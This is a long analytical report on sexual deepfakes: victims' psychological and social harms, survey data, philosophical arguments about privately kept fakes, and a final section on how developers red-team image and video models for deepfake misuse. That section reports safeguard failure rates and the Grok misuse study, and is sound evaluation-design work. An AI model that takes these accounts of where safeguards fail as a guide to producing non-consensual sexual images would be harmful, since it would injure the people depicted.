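These figures cover real and fake images together. Only about one victim in ten reported a deepfake video (2.2% of respondents, out of the 22.6% who were victims), so the totals are almost no guide to how that group was affected. If half of the deepfake video victims, rather than a third, had suffered harm to their mental health, the overall figure would be less than two percentage points higher.

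The gap between women and men may arise partly because men are more often the target of pranks among friends, which would make their incidents milder on average. The same incident may also harm a woman more, because people shame women for sexual images but laugh off those of men. Men may also be less willing to admit harm. One Mexican man told Umbach and colleagues that he did nothing "so as not to be seen as weak".

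A study by Eaton and colleagues in Australia, Britain and the United States, cited in *There is nothing fake about the harm*, found that people judged male victims of sexual deepfakes to be less harmed than female victims. They also judged Black women to be less harmed than Asian or white women. These are outsiders' judgements, but they could affect how much sympathy victims get and whether they ask for help.

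### Comparing victims with other people

Victims can't know how they would have felt without the abuse, so giving victims and non-victims the same symptom questionnaire is a stricter method than asking victims whether the abuse caused their depression. *Victimization as a Result of Non-Consensual Dissemination of Sexting and Psychopathology Correlates* did this with 1,370 people, from those with no online sexual victimization to those who had suffered further abuse because someone had shared their intimate pictures. Scores for depression, anxiety and general psychological problems rose with the number of kinds of victimization.

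The differences were too large to put down to chance, but the comparison included only 43 people whose pictures someone had shared. It also came from a single survey, which can't show whether the abuse came first. People who are already depressed may be more exposed to abuse, or more likely to remember and report it.

Studies disagree about how much the abuse harms men. Umbach and colleagues cite an American study that found worse psychological wellbeing among female victims than among other women, but no such difference among men. In another study they cite, men whose images someone had shared were more than five times as likely as other men to have general psychological symptoms. The ten-country survey's finding that men suffer less is therefore less certain than it appears.

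No study seems to have compared depression, anxiety or trauma symptoms in victims of sexual deepfakes alone with those of other people. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) says it isn't yet clear whether AI-made sexual images of children lead to a distinct pattern of trauma in victims who know about them.

The UN Women survey of women in public life doesn't isolate the psychological effects of deepfakes, because it covered all kinds of online violence. According to Euronews (2026), a quarter of respondents reported anxiety or depression and 13% had a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder. But only 6% reported deepfakes or manipulated images. That is about 38 women, compared with about 83 who had the diagnosis, so most of the women with the diagnosis must have reported no such image.

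A future survey could properly compare symptoms in deepfake victims and victims of real images. Researchers would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 33% and 45% in the share with symptoms. The 2026 survey of more than 7,200 adults probably included about 500 people who had experienced AI-generated abuse. A future survey of that size could include a standard symptom questionnaire.

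### What victims describe

The most detailed accounts come from the 15 Australian victims whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed in June 2024. They were 11 women and four men, aged 18 to 49. Nine had experienced someone making a fake of them, eight someone sharing one, eight a threat to make one and seven a threat to share one. Many had experienced more than one of these. The names below are the researchers' pseudonyms.

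Many victims described anxiety and shame. People who had been threatened said they worried constantly that the image might appear, which affected their everyday decisions and how they presented themselves. Stella, whose ex-partner had put her head on pornographic pictures, became depressed and drank heavily. She said she didn't feel like a victim: "I feel like I'm part of it." All she had done was leave him, yet she blamed herself much as people do when a picture they took is leaked.

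Victims also feared for their work and reputations. Taylor was at work when people began messaging her about an account in her name on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content. The account mixed her own photos with images of her face on another woman's naked body. One of her managers had followed the page and thought it was a "side hustle". Kim worked with children in a small community and feared that somebody would report her as unsuitable. Another woman, Ashanti, worried about what employers' background checks might find, even in 20 years.

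These accounts mainly describe fears of harm to careers. None of the victims quoted in the two papers said she had lost a job, and the interviews took place at one point in time, so they can't show how often the fears came true.

Some victims worried about their physical safety. Kim received threats that someone would come to her workplace, beat her up and kill her mother. Ashanti feared that men who believed a fake would think she was sexually available and approach her. Some of her existing followers tried to sign up to a fake account in her name.

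**Not knowing who had seen the image** kept victims afraid. "The unknown stuff kills you as much as the image," Kim said. Poppy found out about hers only because a stranger emailed her a link, and she still doesn't know who it was. Ashanti wanted assurance that the image was completely gone, but nobody could give her that once a few people had received it.

*There is nothing fake about the harm* compares victims' state to continuous traumatic stress, an idea psychologists developed for people living with political violence. Post-traumatic stress is a reaction to a past event, whereas in continuous traumatic stress the danger is still present and staying alert is a reasonable response. If that description fits, a questionnaire about reactions to a past event could miss part of the harm.

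Several victims changed how they lived. Kim withdrew from social media and group chats and found it stressful to be in a room with people. Stella now sends photos only to close friends and family, in private messages. Another woman, who had been single for a long time, said she would wonder why a new partner wanted a photo of her.

The worst affected victims may have been unable to face an interview, and people who weren't much troubled by the experience may have had little reason to take part. Nearly all the quotations about emotional harm come from women, and the interviews contain little about how the four men felt. The interviews show what harm the abuse can cause, but can't be used to estimate how often it causes that harm.

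#### Evidence from other countries

The consequences can be harsher where a sexual image damages a woman's standing in her family. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), an interview study, describes Riya, a 23-year-old student in Rajshahi who was active in several student organisations. Some of her peers circulated sexually explicit images with her face on them, and the images reached her friends and relatives. People pressured her to resign from every organisation, and her mother told her to give up her studies and leave campus. Riya didn't go to the police because she thought they couldn't identify the perpetrators and that a complaint would attract the media.

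Most of Riya's losses came from the people around her, who treated the images as her disgrace. She might have lost less in a place where people reacted differently. Umbach and colleagues make the related suggestion that European countries have lower rates of image-based abuse because their more relaxed attitudes to nudity make nude pictures less effective for hurting someone.

In American schools, victims often have to keep seeing the perpetrators. According to Common Sense Media, the girls at Westfield High School said they felt humiliated attending classes with the boys who had made fakes of them, and the school suspended only one boy, temporarily. A middle school in Louisiana expelled a victim for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making fake nudes of her and her friends. One of the girls targeted in Iowa found the boys' glances in the hallways so disturbing that she moved to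 online schooling, as Fowler recounts. Such cases reach the news because they are serious, so we can't infer from them what the typical victim experiences.

### What is different about a fake

Most of these harms also follow the sharing of a real intimate photograph. Victims in Flynn and colleagues' study described the same distress, loss of control, strained relationships and fear of the image resurfacing that researchers have documented in people whose real images were shared. The clearest difference is that a deepfake victim may have to prove that the picture isn't her.

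Unlike a woman whose real photo is leaked, a deepfake victim has to argue that the picture is fake. Her best evidence is often the ordinary photo that the perpetrator used, but she can produce it only if she recognises which photo it was. Nobody around one victim, Emilia, knew that the image of her was fake. Another victim, Stella, couldn't see how the police would establish that the pictures weren't of her, and she didn't want to explain them to a male officer.

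Perpetrators exploit this difficulty. Stella's ex-partner sent her the fakes, insisted that they showed her and told her that nobody else would be able to tell. Another victim, Zara, had turned down a friend who was romantically interested in her. He threatened to make naked pictures of her, claim that she had sent them to him and pass them on, and said that no one would know. Flynn and colleagues see the insistence that a fake is real as gaslighting, a form of manipulation that makes people doubt their own judgement. Stella always knew that the pictures weren't of her, so in her case the threat was more that others would believe they were.

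A victim's denial may not convince people that an image is fake. *There is nothing fake about the harm* cites experiments in which some people still believed or relied on deepfake material after learning that it was fabricated. Fowler points out that an image can look like evidence in a way that a sexual rumour can't. Girls in Britain told Internet Matters, an online safety organisation, that they would feel horrified and ashamed by a sexual deepfake of themselves, and would fear that a teacher or parent might think it was genuine.

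Victims of real images sometimes face a milder version of the same burden when they have to rebut a false claim about the image. A Mexican man in the ten-country survey lost a relationship because someone implied that an old photo of him was recent.

A fake can also do serious harm when everyone knows it is fake, so being believed spares a victim only part of the harm. Once the Westfield case became public, nobody had reason to think that the pictures were real, but the girls still felt humiliated because the pictures had sexualized them in front of their classmates without their consent.

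Three other features of deepfakes may add to the harm:

- **Victims can't protect themselves by never taking intimate pictures.** Advice about sharing nudes is no help to someone whose perpetrator used a school portrait.
- **The software may keep the material.** *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes bots that make sexual deepfakes automatically. Victims had no way of knowing whether a bot had stored their images, reused them or added them to its training data.
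- **AI can extend past abuse.** Offenders have used the likenesses of children from known abuse images to make new ones. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* warns that survivors may find their own memories of the abuse distorted.

The evidence that the burden of proof is a distinct harm is reasonable but thin. Flynn and colleagues describe it as one of the most dominant themes in their interviews but don't say how many of the 15 people raised it. They compared their findings with published research on real images but didn't ask a second group of victims the same questions. People interviewed about deepfakes are also likely to mention that the image was fake. This research doesn't show whether deepfakes do more or less harm overall than real images.

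Some victims played down what had happened to them. Two compared it with physical violence, which they hadn't suffered, and one of them wondered whether the perpetrator was really a bad person. Self-reports could therefore understate the harm as well as overstate it.

### Other abuse by the same person

Some of the harm that victims attribute to an image may come from other things the perpetrator did. Stella saw the fakes as part of her ex-partner's wider abuse, and Kim was dealing with death threats as well as an image. Neither woman's distress can be divided neatly between the images and the perpetrator's other acts, and perhaps it shouldn't be, since the images were part of the abuse.

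The problem is more serious for statistics. In the ten-country survey, women were twice as likely as men to say that the perpetrator had also abused them in other ways. Suppose that 30% of female victims and 15% of male victims had suffered such abuse, that 65% of those people reported harm to their mental health and that 25% of all other victims did. The shares reporting harm would then be:

- Women: 0.30 × 0.65 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.37, or 37%.
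- Men: 0.15 × 0.65 + 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.31, or 31%.

With these invented but plausible numbers, about 34% of all victims would report harm, close to the real 33.4%, but only 25% of those whose perpetrator had done nothing else would. Women would be 1.2 times as likely as men to report harm, while the actual ratio is 1.69. In this example, other abuse inflates the overall figure considerably but explains only a small part of the difference between women and men.

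Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by reporting harm separately for victims whom the same person had also abused in other ways and those whom they had not. Following victims over several years would also help, particularly if the study began before the abuse, because some victims would then have symptom scores from before and after it. Neither the ten-country survey nor the Australian interviews followed anyone over time.

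### Whom victims tell and what happens

Young people expect to ask for help more often than victims actually do. In Thorn's *1 in 8 Teens Know Someone Targeted by Deepfake Nudes* (2025), 62% of non-victims said they would tell a parent if someone made a deepfake nude of them, but only 34% of victims had told one.

The sample included only about 82 victims, so the 34% has a margin of error of about ten points, but the gap is much wider than that. However, the comparison is between different people. Some victims may have thought the incident too trivial to mention. Age could also matter, because Thorn surveyed people up to 20 and willingness to confide in parents falls quickly with age. In Common Sense Media's survey, 57% of those aged 13 to 14 said they would feel comfortable talking to a parent or guardian about disturbing AI-generated sexual content, compared with 33% of those aged 15 to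 17.

Among adult victims in the ten-country survey, 30.9% had told nobody, 14.3% had told someone without making a formal report, and 38.8% had reported the abuse. The rest preferred not to say. People who kept quiet said they were embarrassed, wanted to handle it themselves or believed nothing would help.

That belief has some basis. For every action Umbach and colleagues listed, more of the people who had tried it found it unhelpful than helpful. The most common action was confronting the perpetrator. Among people who made a formal report, 36.3% wanted the imagery taken down, 32.5% wanted the perpetrator punished, 27.0% wanted emotional support and 24.3% wanted to find out who the perpetrator was. An online removal form can help only with the first of these.

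Three of the 15 Australian victims tried to report the abuse to police, who took no action in any of their cases. Police advised Kim, who contacted them twice, to change her phone number, and told Talia to "just delete the photo". Other victims were too embarrassed to report, or assumed that the police wouldn't care unless the abuse got worse. In the UN Women survey, 25% of the women had reported online violence to the police and 15% had taken legal action, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. Those figures cover every kind of online abuse, not only deepfakes.

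According to Fowler, platforms often wait for someone to report an image, which leaves the teenager shown in it to get it taken down. In the United States, the Take It Down Act now requires the platforms it covers to remove qualifying images within 48 hours of a valid request. That should speed up removal, but victims still have to find the images and make the request.

Schools are often poorly prepared. *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools* found that many teachers didn't understand that a fake nude, like a real one shared without consent, is a form of sexual abuse, and that schools supported students inconsistently as a result. In Common Sense Media's survey, only 13% of American teenagers said they would feel comfortable talking to a teacher or school counsellor about disturbing AI-generated sexual content.

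Victims who expect others to dismiss a fake are sometimes right. Of the teenagers in the same survey who had seen AI sexual content, 23% thought it was less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt". But 84% of the young people Thorn surveyed said deepfake nudes harm the person shown. Thorn's press release gives this figure as 41%, almost certainly by mistake. That is the share who had heard the term "deepfake nudes", and the release also says that 16% dismissed the threat or thought it depended on the context, which fits with 84%.

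#### Telling a chatbot

Some teenagers now tell an AI chatbot about the abuse. In the Australian survey, 18.7% had told a chatbot and 13.2% had told authorities. These appear to be percentages of the 188 victims who had told anyone, which would be about 35 and 25 people, or 12% and 9% of all 288 victims. The difference of about ten people could easily be due to chance.

Boys were more likely than girls to have told a chatbot (27.1% vs. 14.6%), while girls were more likely to have told a parent (61.3% vs. 33.7%). Only about one in seven cases involved AI, so most of these teenagers were not victims of deepfakes.

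ICMEC Australia's figures conflict on the more worrying claim, that victims tell chatbots instead of people. It reports that only 18.9% of the victims who told an AI had also told a human, which would mean that about 28 teenagers had told only an AI. But the shares of victims who told one, two, three or four kinds of recipient add up to 65.3%, and 64.6% told at least one human. That leaves 0.7%, or about two people, who told only an AI.

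The confidence interval for the 18.9%, 13.8% to 25.5%, is also much too narrow for a group of 35. It fits a group of about 186, the number who had told a human. The percentage is most likely reversed, meaning that 18.9% of the teenagers who told a human had also told an AI. If so, nearly all of those who confided in a chatbot also confided in a person.

Using a chatbot this way also seems to be part of a wider habit, since about 12% of all the teenagers surveyed told an AI about hurtful experiences at least once a week. The researchers did not ask whether the chatbot's reply helped or led anyone to report the abuse. A chatbot could be a private first step for someone too embarrassed to tell a parent, or it could give bad advice about blackmail, and there is no evidence yet on which is more common.

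### Effects on people who are not victims

Sexual deepfakes also affect people who have never been in one. In Common Sense Media's survey, 67% of American teenagers were at least somewhat worried that someone would make a deepfake of them without their consent.

| What worried teenagers did | Share of worried teenagers | Share of all teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Became more careful about what they post | 38% | About 25% |
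| Made their social media accounts private | 30% | About 20% |
| Posted fewer pictures and videos of themselves | 23% | About 15% |
| Deleted social media accounts entirely | 9% | About 6% |

About 5% of teenagers had deleted accounts, the least common reaction, and about the same share had seen AI sexual content of themselves. Many more had made smaller changes. Fowler reports that girls were more worried than boys, so girls may also be cutting back more on what they do online, though he gives no figures for the changes by sex.

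The table may overstate how much of this behavior is due to deepfakes. Teenagers make accounts private for many reasons, including their parents' rules. Because the researchers asked only the worried teenagers, and not the other third, we can't tell how many would have done it anyway. A few of the worried teenagers were also already victims.

Australian teenagers seem less worried than the Americans surveyed, but the questions differed, and the American figure includes people who were only "somewhat" worried. In the ICMEC Australia survey, 33.9% were at least moderately worried that someone would use AI to make a fake image of them or of someone they cared about. Girls were more likely than boys to be at least moderately worried (38.5% against 29.7%), but there was no clear difference in the shares who were very or extremely worried.

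Women in public life have more to lose by withdrawing, because their work depends on being visible. More than 40% of the women in the UN Women survey had censored themselves on social media to avoid abuse, and 19% had held back from speaking out at work, according to Euronews. As with the mental health figures, deepfakes can explain only part of this, because most of the women did not report being targeted by one. Fear of becoming a target may still have influenced some of them.

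Posting less offers limited protection. A private account keeps out strangers but not classmates, colleagues or a partner, and people who know the victim make many of these images. One photo from a school website or a friend's account can be enough to make a deepfake. People who withdraw therefore lose some of their social or professional life while remaining almost as easy to target as before.

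## Whether an image that is never shared or never discovered does harm

Almost all the harm that victims describe began when they, or people around them, learned that an image existed or might exist. Some makers keep the image to themselves, and the person in it never finds out. Philosophers disagree about whether this harms her, in the sense of making her life go worse. They also disagree about whether it wrongs her, in the sense of treating her in a way she has a right to object to. On balance, a secret fake wrongs the person in it and puts her at risk, but it harms her only if it affects her life in some way.

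### The argument that it harms nobody

The argument has four steps:

1. An image harms the person in it only if it affects her life, for example her feelings, reputation, relationships, job or safety.
2. An image that she never hears of, and that only the maker sees, has no such effect.
3. Such an image therefore doesn't harm her, and making it is like having a private sexual fantasy about her.
4. Sexual fantasies about other people are normally permissible, so making the image is too.

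Harm, in the ordinary sense of the word, requires an effect, and researchers rely on this idea when they survey victims about their mental health or relationships. Whether a secret image has an effect is a factual question that depends on whether it stays secret and whether the maker treats the woman depicted as he did before. The comparison of a secret image with a fantasy is the most disputed step, because it assumes that an act can't be wrong unless it harms someone.

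### The pervert's dilemma

The philosopher Carl Öhman called this problem the "pervert's dilemma" in a paper discussed in *Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma* (Malbas, 2019). In his example, A posts ordinary videos of themselves online, and B uses them to make a pornographic deepfake of A, knowing that A would object. The technology guarantees that A can never find out and nobody else can get a copy.

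Öhman thinks most people would still say that B did something wrong. But most people also accept private sexual fantasies, and under these conditions it is hard to name a moral difference between having one and doing what B did. Someone who believes all three has to give one up.

Neither the effort involved nor the risk that others will see it explains why a private deepfake would be wrong if a daydream isn't. Making a video may take more effort than daydreaming, but effort doesn't make an elaborate daydream wrong, and a deepfake now takes only a few clicks. Other people could also find or copy a video file, but in this example nobody does.

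If we consider only A and B, Öhman himself finds no moral difference between the video and a fantasy. But he argues that deepfake pornography, a practice in which mostly men make and watch sexual images of women who haven't agreed to it, helps to reduce women to sexual objects. Fantasies are common to both sexes, and no comparable network of producers, customers and websites lies behind them. He compares the practice to a heap of sand, which is still a heap after someone removes one grain. The practice would be just as harmful with one video fewer, so he condemns it without finding the single secret video wrong.

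Öhman's answer solves the dilemma, but it means that a woman who objected to a video of herself would have a complaint against the practice and no particular complaint against the man who made it. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, makes this objection to arguments about harm to women as a group. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, adds that most people would also think a rich, white, heterosexual man wronged by a secret deepfake of himself, which gender inequality can't explain. Surveys suggest that men are a substantial minority of victims, so the problem for Öhman's answer is practical as well as theoretical.

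### Replies to the argument

#### Using someone's likeness without consent

Benn begins with real photographs. Two people who agree to have sex have not agreed to be recorded, so someone who films them with a hidden camera in their holiday flat wrongs them. A sexual image therefore needs its own consent. Benn bases this requirement on two links between people and photographs of them. Others can recognise them in the picture, and the picture is a physical trace of them, made by light from their bodies.

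Editing a photograph need not break either link. People have retouched photographs since photography began, and phone filters now alter a picture before anyone takes it, so there is no sharp line between photographs and edited images. When someone adds sexual content to an ordinary portrait, the result is pornography of that person and requires their consent, no matter who sees it.

Guests recorded by a hidden camera seem wronged even if they never find out, which makes the camera a persuasive comparison for an undiscovered deepfake. But a hidden camera captures something private, whereas a deepfake reveals nothing true about the person's body or sex life. Benn replies that people often give up privacy willingly, and that losing it is a violation only when they haven't consented.

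Kirkpatrick compares the maker of a secret deepfake to a trespasser who does no damage. The owner is no worse off, but the trespasser has still ignored the owner's authority over the house. In another example, A owes B £50, and B forges A's signature on a cheque for that amount. The amount is correct, but B has made a decision that was A's to make. Kirkpatrick argues that people have a similar authority over their likeness, and that deepfake software violates it by using a person's face to create a performance she never gave.

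This also explains why fantasies are different. Someone who fantasises about a yearbook photo makes nothing outside his own head. A painter does make something, but he interprets the face through his own skill. The distinction between painting and software is harder to defend. Öhman considers a man who draws realistic pornographic pictures of women he has seen that day and then destroys them. On Kirkpatrick's account, those drawings seem permissible, while a much cruder picture from a nudify app is not.

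Kirkpatrick acknowledges a "genuine intuition stalemate" with readers who see nothing wrong in a private deepfake. The philosophers Story and Jenkins, whom Kirkpatrick criticises, think the wrong is in distorting how other people see someone. They find it "not obvious" that someone who makes an image and guards it for his own use does anything inherently wrong.

Consent also doesn't explain why a sexual fake should be worse than any other fake. Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, argues that people who accept online sex work can't consistently hold that sexual fakes are worse. One possible answer, from Benn's account, is that consent to sex follows stricter rules than other consent. A relative can agree to surgery on behalf of an unconscious patient, but nobody can agree to sex or pornography on someone else's behalf. If sexual consent is special in this way, ignoring it may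 be a more serious wrong.

The consent argument is the best reply because it still applies to the secret image in Öhman's example. But it shows only that the person in the image is wronged, not that they are harmed. Kirkpatrick considers the harms of deepfakes secondary to the violation of authority and accepts that the secret image causes the person in it no physical or psychological damage.

#### The chance of a leak

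Prindle Institute's *The Wrong of Explicit Simulated Depictions* points out that a fake, unlike a fantasy, can become public. Öhman's example rules this out, but real makers can't guarantee that an image will stay private. The company behind a nudify app may keep a copy, someone else may pick up the maker's phone, or a man who meant to keep the picture private may send it to others after an argument.

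Even a small yearly risk that an image gets out adds up over time. At a hypothetical 2% a year, the chance that it gets out within ten years is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Nobody has measured the real rate, but most of the young people in Thorn's small sample who had made such images had shared at least some of them. It is therefore reasonable to expect a considerable risk of sharing when an image is made, which also matters for how developers score their models' failures.

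The risk that the image will become public justifies objecting to it even if that never happens, much as we object to drunk driving when the driver gets home safely. But that risk disappears if the maker deletes every copy, and nude paintings and explicit diaries carry it too.

#### The effect on women as a group

Other scholars share Öhman's concern about the wider practice. In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022), Rini and Cohen describe how pornographic deepfakes fuse parts of different women into a pliable character who can't consent to anything. According to Mahr, the aim is often to assert power over the woman shown, not to fool anyone.

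These arguments are strongest for images that circulate. A picture that only one man sees can affect other women mainly by changing how he treats them, or through the money and business he gives the tool's makers. Both effects are plausible, but the evidence for them is weak. Benn notes that researchers have struggled to show that viewing pornography causes any harm, and deliberately does not rely on claims that it does.

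#### The harm of not knowing

Victims say that not knowing who has seen an image can be as bad as the image itself. This worry starts when they learn that an image exists, or when someone threatens to make one, so an image they never learn about can't cause it. Secret images still do harm indirectly. Because some people make them without telling anyone, no one can be sure they aren't in one, and a woman may worry for years about an image that doesn't exist.

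### Four cases

**An unshared image that the victim never hears of** is the best case for the argument that a private fake harms nobody. If the maker is a stranger and deletes the file, it is hard to identify any harm to her. But Öhman's example doesn't rule out that the maker treats her differently. A colleague who regularly looks at fakes of her may stare at her, stop taking her seriously or press her for a date. She would then be worse off without knowing why. Many makers know the person in the image, so it will often be doubtful that a secret image has no effect.

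**The same image found on a phone** can do severe harm, even though the maker has done nothing new. In one of the Reddit posts described earlier, a woman discovered that her boyfriend was making fakes of her friends and family. Victims can also learn by chance about images that are already online. The streamer Brandon Ewing accidentally showed a deepfake pornography site during a live broadcast, which is how several female streamers, some of them his former friends, learned that they were on it (Axbom). Breeze Liu, whose face a friend found on pornographic images, said, "my whole world fell apart at that moment" (Stall, in *From Consent to Control*).

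If only effects matter, the harm began when the victim discovered the image. Her distress did begin then, but it is about something that had already happened. If making the image had been innocent, her reaction would rest on a mistake, and few people would tell her so. This supports the view that the maker had wronged her all along. It isn't conclusive, since many people would also be upset to learn the details of a colleague's fantasies about them, and we don't usually conclude that having the fantasies was wrong.

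**A threat with no image behind it** can still harm the victim, who may pay, lose sleep or withdraw from friends. This fits the argument that harm needs an effect, because the threat has effects. Benn's and Kirkpatrick's arguments don't apply, because the wrong is coercion and nobody has used the victim's likeness. A few adults in the 2026 survey of three countries admitted making such threats. AI makes the bluff more believable, because the victim knows how quickly the blackmailer could produce a picture.

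**An image openly labelled as fake** deceives nobody at first, and the label may spare the victim from having to prove that the picture isn't real. But the picture still displays her sexually. Few people believed the pornographic video of the journalist Rana Ayyub, according to Mahr, yet it set off a wave of sexual abuse and rape threats. *How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm* (Fisher, 2026) makes the same point about women whose clothes Grok removed in pictures on X, where everyone could see that the images came from a chatbot. Labels are also easily lost when someone crops or copies a picture. On Kirkpatrick's view, even a label that stayed on wouldn't help, because admitting to a forgery doesn't make it permissible.

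The last three cases show that harm depends mostly on what the victim and the people around her know or fear, not on whether the image is believable or even exists. Of the four cases, only the image that nobody knows about could therefore be harmless.

### What the public thinks

Öhman offered no data for his claim that most people would condemn the secret video. Researchers have since asked the public related questions, though none of the surveys described here used his exact example.

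In the ten-country survey, Umbach and colleagues asked whether various acts should be a crime, on a scale from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely). The average was above zero for every act in every country, so respondents leaned towards making all of them crimes, though they judged some acts worse than others.

| Act judged worse | Compared with | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a deepfake of an ordinary person | Viewing one | 0.68 |
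| Filming or photographing someone without consent | Making a deepfake of them | 0.56 |
| Paying someone to make a deepfake | Making it oneself | 0.33 |
| Sharing a real image without consent | Sharing a deepfake | 0.27 |

The gap between real and fake images is about twice as large for making them as for sharing them. Perhaps people think a secret recording intrudes on someone in a way that a fake does not, and that this matters less once the image is shared. Whether the person was a celebrity made almost no difference.

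The survey statement closest to the case of an unshared image was that people "shouldn't get upset" if someone creates a digitally altered video of them without permission. It didn't mention sharing. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the average was below 2 in every country, and the typical answer was 1. But respondents were judging a case in which the person had found out about the video, and some may have imagined that others had seen it too.

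*'It's still abuse'* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026) came closer to testing private use. It gave 7,231 people in Australia, Britain and the United States scenarios that varied the target and what the maker did with the content. Respondents strongly condemned the abuse overall, but found content made only for personal use less unacceptable than content meant for distribution. They also judged fakes of intimate partners more harshly than fakes of celebrities. In another scenario study, *Violation of my body*, respondents were more tolerant of a partner who made such an image than of a stranger, but only if the partner meant no harm. Lack of consent, the core of Benn's argument, was the most common reason for finding the images unacceptable.

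British opinion looks more divided in a survey of 1,700 people that the consultancy Crest Advisory ran for the police. The National Police Chiefs' Council's press release *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025) reports that one in four saw nothing wrong with creating and sharing sexual deepfakes without consent or felt neutral about it. In one scenario, someone makes a fake of their partner, tells them about it and shares it after an argument. Of those surveyed, 13% said this should be legally and morally acceptable, and another 9% were neutral. People who found such acts acceptable were more likely to be men under 45, to watch pornography and to agree with misogynistic statements.

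The one-in-four figure is about shared images, so it doesn't measure support for the argument about private ones. Acceptance of private images may be higher, since respondents in the other surveys judged them less harshly.

These surveys can measure how widely people share an intuition, and they support Öhman's guess that most people disapprove, but they can't show whether an unseen image harms anyone. Answers to a question about crime also reflect views on intent, punishment and what the police can enforce. A respondent who condemns a private fake may think it is wrong in itself, worry that it will leak, or both. Most respondents in the ten-country survey also knew little or nothing about deepfake pornography until the researchers described it to them.

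Outsiders are also unreliable judges of how much victims suffer. Most respondents in the British survey thought being a victim of a sexual deepfake was less harmful than other listed offences, including phone theft and scams. Victims' own accounts of anxiety, shame and fear suggest this is often wrong, although some victims report little harm.

Public opinion can add to the harm, however. Victims who expect friends or police to consider a deepfake less serious than a stolen phone have less reason to tell them. Only 4% of people who reported their abuse to the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline had also reported it to the police. That figure covers real images as well as fakes, and fear of a dismissive response is only one possible reason it is so low.

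## Which misuse model evaluations should simulate

Before releasing an image or video model, developers try to make it produce forbidden content and count how often they succeed. For sexual deepfakes, the result depends on the threat model, security researchers' term for assumptions about who might misuse a system, against whom, with what material and for what purpose. A system could pass a test that simulates a stranger typing a film star's name but fail one that simulates a 15-year-old uploading a classmate's photo.

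A safeguard can look better than it is when it is tested against the wrong kind of misuse. In *BODYBENCH*, Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) tested four methods of adding faint noise to a photo before its owner posts it, so that AI editing will fail. Earlier researchers had tested such methods on harmless edits, such as putting a new background behind an unchanged person. A nudify tool does the opposite, keeping the face and surroundings and replacing the body. On nudifying edits, only one of the four methods gave strong protection, and only under conditions that nobody posting a photo could count on. The pixel-by-pixel measures that earlier researchers used were almost uncorrelated with whether the result showed nudity.

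### How developers test now

OpenAI's image service checks the user's request, any uploaded picture and the finished image. For the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a document on safety testing, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden images of every kind and generated 3,112 images from them. An automated grader, which judged each image ten times, found that 685 broke the rules. The checks caught 658 of these and missed 27, or 0.9% of all the images. The total combines violence, extremism, sexual content and other categories, so we can't tell from it how many of the 27 were sexual, or how many of those showed a real person.

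In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, 0.52% of the sexual prompts produced a forbidden image that the user would have seen, compared with 2.07% for the previous version. These percentages, and the others in the same part of the results, fit a test of 193 prompts in which the new model failed once and the old one four times. With one failure in 193, the true rate on prompts like these could be nearly 3%, and OpenAI notes that the improvement isn't statistically significant.

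OpenAI may not count sexual deepfakes in the sexual category. It puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in an "other" category with religious figures, satire and attempts to trick the system. That category contains just over 900 prompts, judging by its percentages. So the card gives no failure rate for sexual images of real people. It also doesn't separate edits of an uploaded photo from pictures made from text alone, or famous targets from private ones. OpenAI may well test these things internally. It says it has studied how harms arise in actual use and runs several sets of evaluations on content involving minors, but it publishes no figures from either.

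OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), for a video model, is more informative because it reports sexual content with and without a person's likeness separately. The safeguards blocked 98.40% of unsafe videos with a likeness and 96.04% of those without. OpenAI also measured how often harmless requests got through (97.60% with a likeness), which matters because a system that refused every request involving a person would otherwise get a perfect score. But at launch Sora 2 blocked videos of real people other than users who had agreed to lend their likeness, and it restricted uploads of photos showing realistic people. The figures are therefore probably weak evidence of how well the safeguards handle the usual starting point of a sexual deepfake, an uploaded photo of someone who hasn't consented. Outside testers tried forbidden uploads, but OpenAI published no separate results for them.

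BodyBench has the most relevant pictures of any published benchmark. Its 648 AI-generated images show adults in shirts and jeans, half of them women, in everyday places such as a park or a kitchen. The two closest earlier sets contain 42 and 75 images, some of animals and objects. But BodyBench was built to test protective noise and doesn't measure whether a commercial chatbot refuses a request. It also shows everyone full length, while the earlier sets mostly show people from the chest up. Qiwei and colleagues consider chest-up photos a flaw because the body isn't visible, but a school portrait is framed much the same way, so a realistic test needs both kinds of photo.

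Outside groups have mostly investigated after the abuse began. Soon after xAI added image editing to Grok in December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that the chatbot had generated millions of sexualized images on X. An audit by the researcher Lefkowitz examined 43 incidents. Neither could show what share of all image requests to Grok were for sexualized images.

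### What people asked Grok to do

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, a November 2026 study by Nicolò Fontana, Vahid Rahimzadeh and Savvas Zannettou of Delft University of Technology, comes closer to answering that question. X had refused the team access to its data, so they set up ten accounts that loaded Grok's most recent public replies at random times from 19 February to 27 March 2026. They collected about two million conversations. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the pictures were still available for 50,041.

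An open-source AI model flagged 2,643 of these conversations as ones where a user asked Grok for a sexualized image of a real person and got one. One researcher checked all of them and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with images. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Excluding them lowers the share to 2.94%.

The true share may be higher. The researchers checked the AI model's work on 200 conversations, 100 that it had flagged and 100 that it hadn't. Its published accuracy is consistent with one missed case among the unflagged 100. If 1% of all 47,398 unflagged conversations were missed cases, there would be about 470 more cases and the share would rise to 4%. But a single miss is too little evidence to correct the share with confidence.

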